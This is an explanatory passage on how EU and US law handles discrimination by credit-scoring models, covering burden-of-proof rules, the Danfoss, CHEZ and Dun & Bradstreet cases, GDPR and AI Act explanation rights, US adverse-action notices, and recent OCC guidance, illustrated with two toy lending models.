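A court that considers an explanation of a model has to apply rules about who must prove what. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, a claimant first establishes facts from which the court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. The EU's directives on sex discrimination and on equal treatment at work contain the same rule. EU law bans race and sex discrimination in lending as well as employment, but its general ban on disability discrimination covers only work, so a disabled person who is refused a loan has to rely mainly on national law.

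### Criteria and outcome figures

The best evidence of direct discrimination is the model's criteria. Model A's formula, 3I − 2G, would nearly prove direct discrimination by itself because it subtracts two points from everyone in group 1. If G is race, the lender can't defend the penalty by showing that group 1 defaults more often. The directive allows only narrow exceptions, such as genuine occupational requirements.

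Model B's formula, 3I − 2Z, is much less useful to a claimant. To establish indirect discrimination, the claimant has to use the approval rates of 40% and 10% to show that the neutral rule about districts puts group 1 at a particular disadvantage. The lender can still win if the district penalty is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. To show that, it would need default records for people with the same income in both districts, and an answer to anyone who produced an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between the groups. In Alcarva's study, adversarial debiasing produced a model that was more accurate and less unequal than the original logistic regression, which would make the original hard to defend as necessary.

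A claimant may not even need to know the criterion. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women earn less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. The same reasoning would let a refused applicant rely on the approval rates while Model B stayed secret. However, the case was about equal pay, and a court might not extend it to lending.

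Whether discrimination is direct or indirect can also depend on facts outside the model. In the CHEZ case of 2015, a Bulgarian electricity company mounted meters at least six metres up in a mainly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The CJEU held that this could be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. Model B's penalty might therefore be direct discrimination if the lender included district because of the residents' ethnic origin. Neither the formula nor a post-hoc explanation shows why a developer chose an input, so a claimant would need emails, design documents or testimony.

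### Why explanations help claimants more than defendants

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examine whether the results of post-hoc methods can meet the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They argue that these methods only approximate a model's logic and can't guarantee correct findings. They consider the methods useful in many cases, but not as the only means of guaranteeing fair outcomes. They also regard EU non-discrimination law as inadequate for algorithmic decisions.

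The rules of proof make this a stronger argument against defendants than against claimants. A claimant needs only enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, and a high importance score for race could contribute to that even though such scores are sometimes wrong. But a defendant has to prove that discrimination did not happen.

Suppose the lender using Model B gives the court Shapley values of zero for group. The court can't tell from these values whether the lender explained the model it uses, or whether it tried several methods and kept the one that gave zero. Even an honest lender can use the values to answer only the accusation that its model uses group directly, and the gap in approval rates remains.

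A readable model removes the doubt about the method. Anyone can see that the formula 3I − 2Z doesn't use G for any applicant. The court still needs evidence that the lender used this formula, and the lender still has to justify the penalty on district 1. Vale and colleagues' warning about relying on a single method therefore also applies to reading a model.

Testing a model is nearly as good as reading its formula for finding out whether it uses group membership directly. A court-appointed expert could check that the model reproduces the lender's recorded decisions, then rerun it with every applicant's group switched. The test can't guarantee how the model would treat applicants unlike those in the records, but it confirms that the expert has the right model, which reading a formula does not.

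Explanations have a more limited use in indirect discrimination cases. Once approval rates show a gap between groups, average Shapley values for each group can identify district as the input the lender has to justify.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

A refused applicant usually has only the lender's letter and no access to the model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some rights to more information. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. Companies may still make them when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

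These rights also apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract, according to legal commentary published by Mondaq.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU set out what the information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

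An Austrian court ruled that the company had not explained itself properly, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. CK took the matter to a court in Vienna, whose expert recommended that the company disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also provide a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

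The CJEU instead held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The complexity of a model also doesn't excuse a company from giving an explanation. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, meaning information about how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result.

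The judgment therefore does not favour models just because they are readable. Model B's formula is so short that it might serve as an explanation with a few words added. A statistician can read the French benefits fund's list of 17 weights, but it would probably still need a summary.

The words "actually applied" do create a problem for surrogates. If a high-income member of group 1 in district 1 were refused a loan, the auditor's surrogate for Model B would attribute the refusal to group, although the lender applied a penalty to district. A counterfactual found by running the model would correctly show that the applicant would have got the loan if they lived in district 0.

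That explanation is accurate but falls far short of proving discrimination. The 50 high-income members of group 0 in district 1 would receive the same explanation, and it does not show that 200 members of group 1 received it too. If more than one change would reverse a refusal, the company could also choose to mention the least suspicious one, as Goethals and colleagues warned.

The CJEU's ruling on secrecy may be more useful for detecting discrimination. A company that considers the information a trade secret, or thinks it would reveal other people's data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A court could use a list of other people's scores, like the one the expert proposed, to check whether an explanation was true. If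 the list also recorded each person's sex or ethnic origin, the court could calculate the gap in scores between groups. But the right protects a person's ability to understand and contest a decision about them, and the CJEU did not extend it to figures by group.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds another right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those for judging creditworthiness, choosing job applicants and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

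Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a decision by a loan officer who considers a score along with other information. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Like the GDPR, it entitles an individual to an explanation of one decision, but not to figures for other people.

It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. The original act set 2 August 2026 as the date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems. Although those requirements are in a different chapter from Article 86, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in the chapter affected by the proposed delay. A refused applicant therefore has a more secure claim under the GDPR, at least when the decision was automated.

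### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. According to FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to send notices that specifically and accurately explain the principal reasons for a refusal or a higher rate. The duty covers complex models too. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), nine federal departments and agencies cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's position that using complex or opaque technology is no defence for breaking these laws.

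The official commentary on the lending rules describes two ways to choose the reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. For Model B, the average applicant gets 1.5 points for income and −1 for district, so the second method gives these results:

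| Refused applicants | Group 0 | Group 1 | Income shortfall | District shortfall | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, district 1 | 50 | 200 | −1.5 | 1 | District |
| Low income, district 0 | 200 | 50 | 1.5 | −1 | Income |
| Low income, district 1 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 1 | Income, district |

The shortfalls are the Shapley values with random replacement, but with opposite signs. A lender using a neural network has no points to compare and may use Shapley values instead. The choice of replacement then affects whether the notice is accurate. With matched replacement, the lender could list group as a reason for a refusal by Model B, even though Model B ignores group. It is therefore sensible for lenders to validate explanation techniques for each context, as FinRegLab suggests.

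A single letter that lists district identifies a criterion but doesn't show its effect on the groups. Comparing many letters can reveal more. Here, 400 of the 450 letters to group 1 (89%) list district, compared with 100 of the 300 to group 0 (33%). A regulator that knew each person's group could make this comparison without seeing the model, provided the reasons were accurate. The duty to give reasons does not require lenders to make the comparison themselves.

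### Disparate impact after the changes of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stopped examining for disparate impact in July. It has told examiners not to request or review a bank's own analysis of disparate impact (OCC, 2025), and has crossed out references to the subject in the online copy of its handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) made a similar change in August, but the Federal Reserve had not when Bank Director, a trade publication, described the new policies.

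Regulators have since withdrawn other fair-lending guidance. In August 2026, seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 document that encouraged lenders to set up special credit programmes for underserved communities, according to *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026).

These decisions affect what regulators look for, but courts may still accept claims that regulators no longer pursue. Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims has been uncertain since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules in July 2026. In 2015, however, the Supreme Court accepted these claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and an agency can't overrule that decision. Some states also have their own discrimination laws.

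The 2015 decision requires a claimant to identify a policy that caused the disparity, so outcome figures alone are not enough. A claimant might argue that the whole model is the policy, but showing that the district penalty produced the gap would be safer. An explanation or a series of test runs could supply that evidence. Explanations may therefore matter more to an American mortgage claimant than to a European one who can rely on the reasoning in Danfoss.

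The OCC still examines banks for disparate treatment, including by analysing mortgage data. An older version of its handbook describes how the OCC used regression in some examinations to help determine whether race, national origin or sex had been a factor in credit decisions. Such a regression is a surrogate for the bank's decisions. If the regression omitted district, it would wrongly suggest that Model B used group, as the auditor's surrogate would. If it included district, it would show no effect of group, and an examiner barred from considering disparate impact would have no reason to look further, so the bank could keep the 30-point gap without having to justify it to the OCC.

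### The OCC's guidance on AI

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI. The term "super intelligence" comes from a presidential order and here means what the law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other business. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and to consider a system's possible consequences, its power to act and the degree of human oversight rather than its technical sophistication.

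Explainability has a small place in the OCC's framework. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is one of the factors a bank could consider when classifying a system's risk. The framework also acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, while leaving banks' legal obligations unchanged. It sets no enforceable standards, though banks usually follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026).

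In a footnote, the OCC says that the framework is more relevant to generative AI, such as language models, and to AI agents. For other models, including most of the credit models discussed so far, such as logistic regressions and boosted trees, it refers examiners to guidance that it issued with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC in April. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that introduced this guidance, describes principles for developing, validating and monitoring models. The OCC expects these principles to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow them. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

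Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the November framework soon after it appeared. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that it leaves banks to judge how AI affects fair lending. The group also thinks the framework neglects the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk.

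The complaint about inconsistency has some basis. The OCC does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but Morrison Foerster's summary includes a suggestion that boards may set one. The complaint about boards is harder to support fully, because the framework does discuss their role, though only as something banks may consider.

Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. American law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, so the guarantee would add less than it appears to. Audits would add more if the auditors could run the models and compare decisions by group, which a refused applicant cannot do.

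### What a regulator could ask for

None of these rules requires an interpretable model. A lender can use a neural network in Europe if it can explain its decisions intelligibly, and in the United States if it can give accurate reasons. The rules come closest to Rudin's position in requiring accuracy, since a lender that can't find out why its model refused someone can't lawfully make up a reason. Lenders can often meet that requirement with counterfactual tests, without making the whole model interpretable.

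A regulator looking for discrimination could ask for access to the model rather than for a particular type of model. It could require lenders to keep each version they use, with the inputs and decisions, so that an examiner could rerun old cases with the protected attribute or a suspected proxy changed. Article 58 of the GDPR could support this in Europe, since it already lets data protection authorities obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work.

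The regulator would also need decisions broken down by group, and evidence that the lender had looked for a less discriminatory model of similar accuracy. Rudin's weaker proposal, which would make organisations report how well interpretable models perform on the same task, could be part of that search if they also reported each group's approval rate. A lender that had rejected an equally accurate interpretable model with a smaller gap in approval rates between groups would struggle to claim that its own model was necessary.

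The main practical obstacle is getting data on group membership. The GDPR tightly restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex. If a lender estimates ethnicity from surnames and addresses, errors in the estimates carry over into the approval rates calculated for each group. In the lending example, an auditor who guessed group from district would assign everyone in district 1 to group 1 and everyone in district 0 to group 0. Model B would then appear to approve 50% of group 0 and nobody in group 1, when the actual rates are 40% and 10%.
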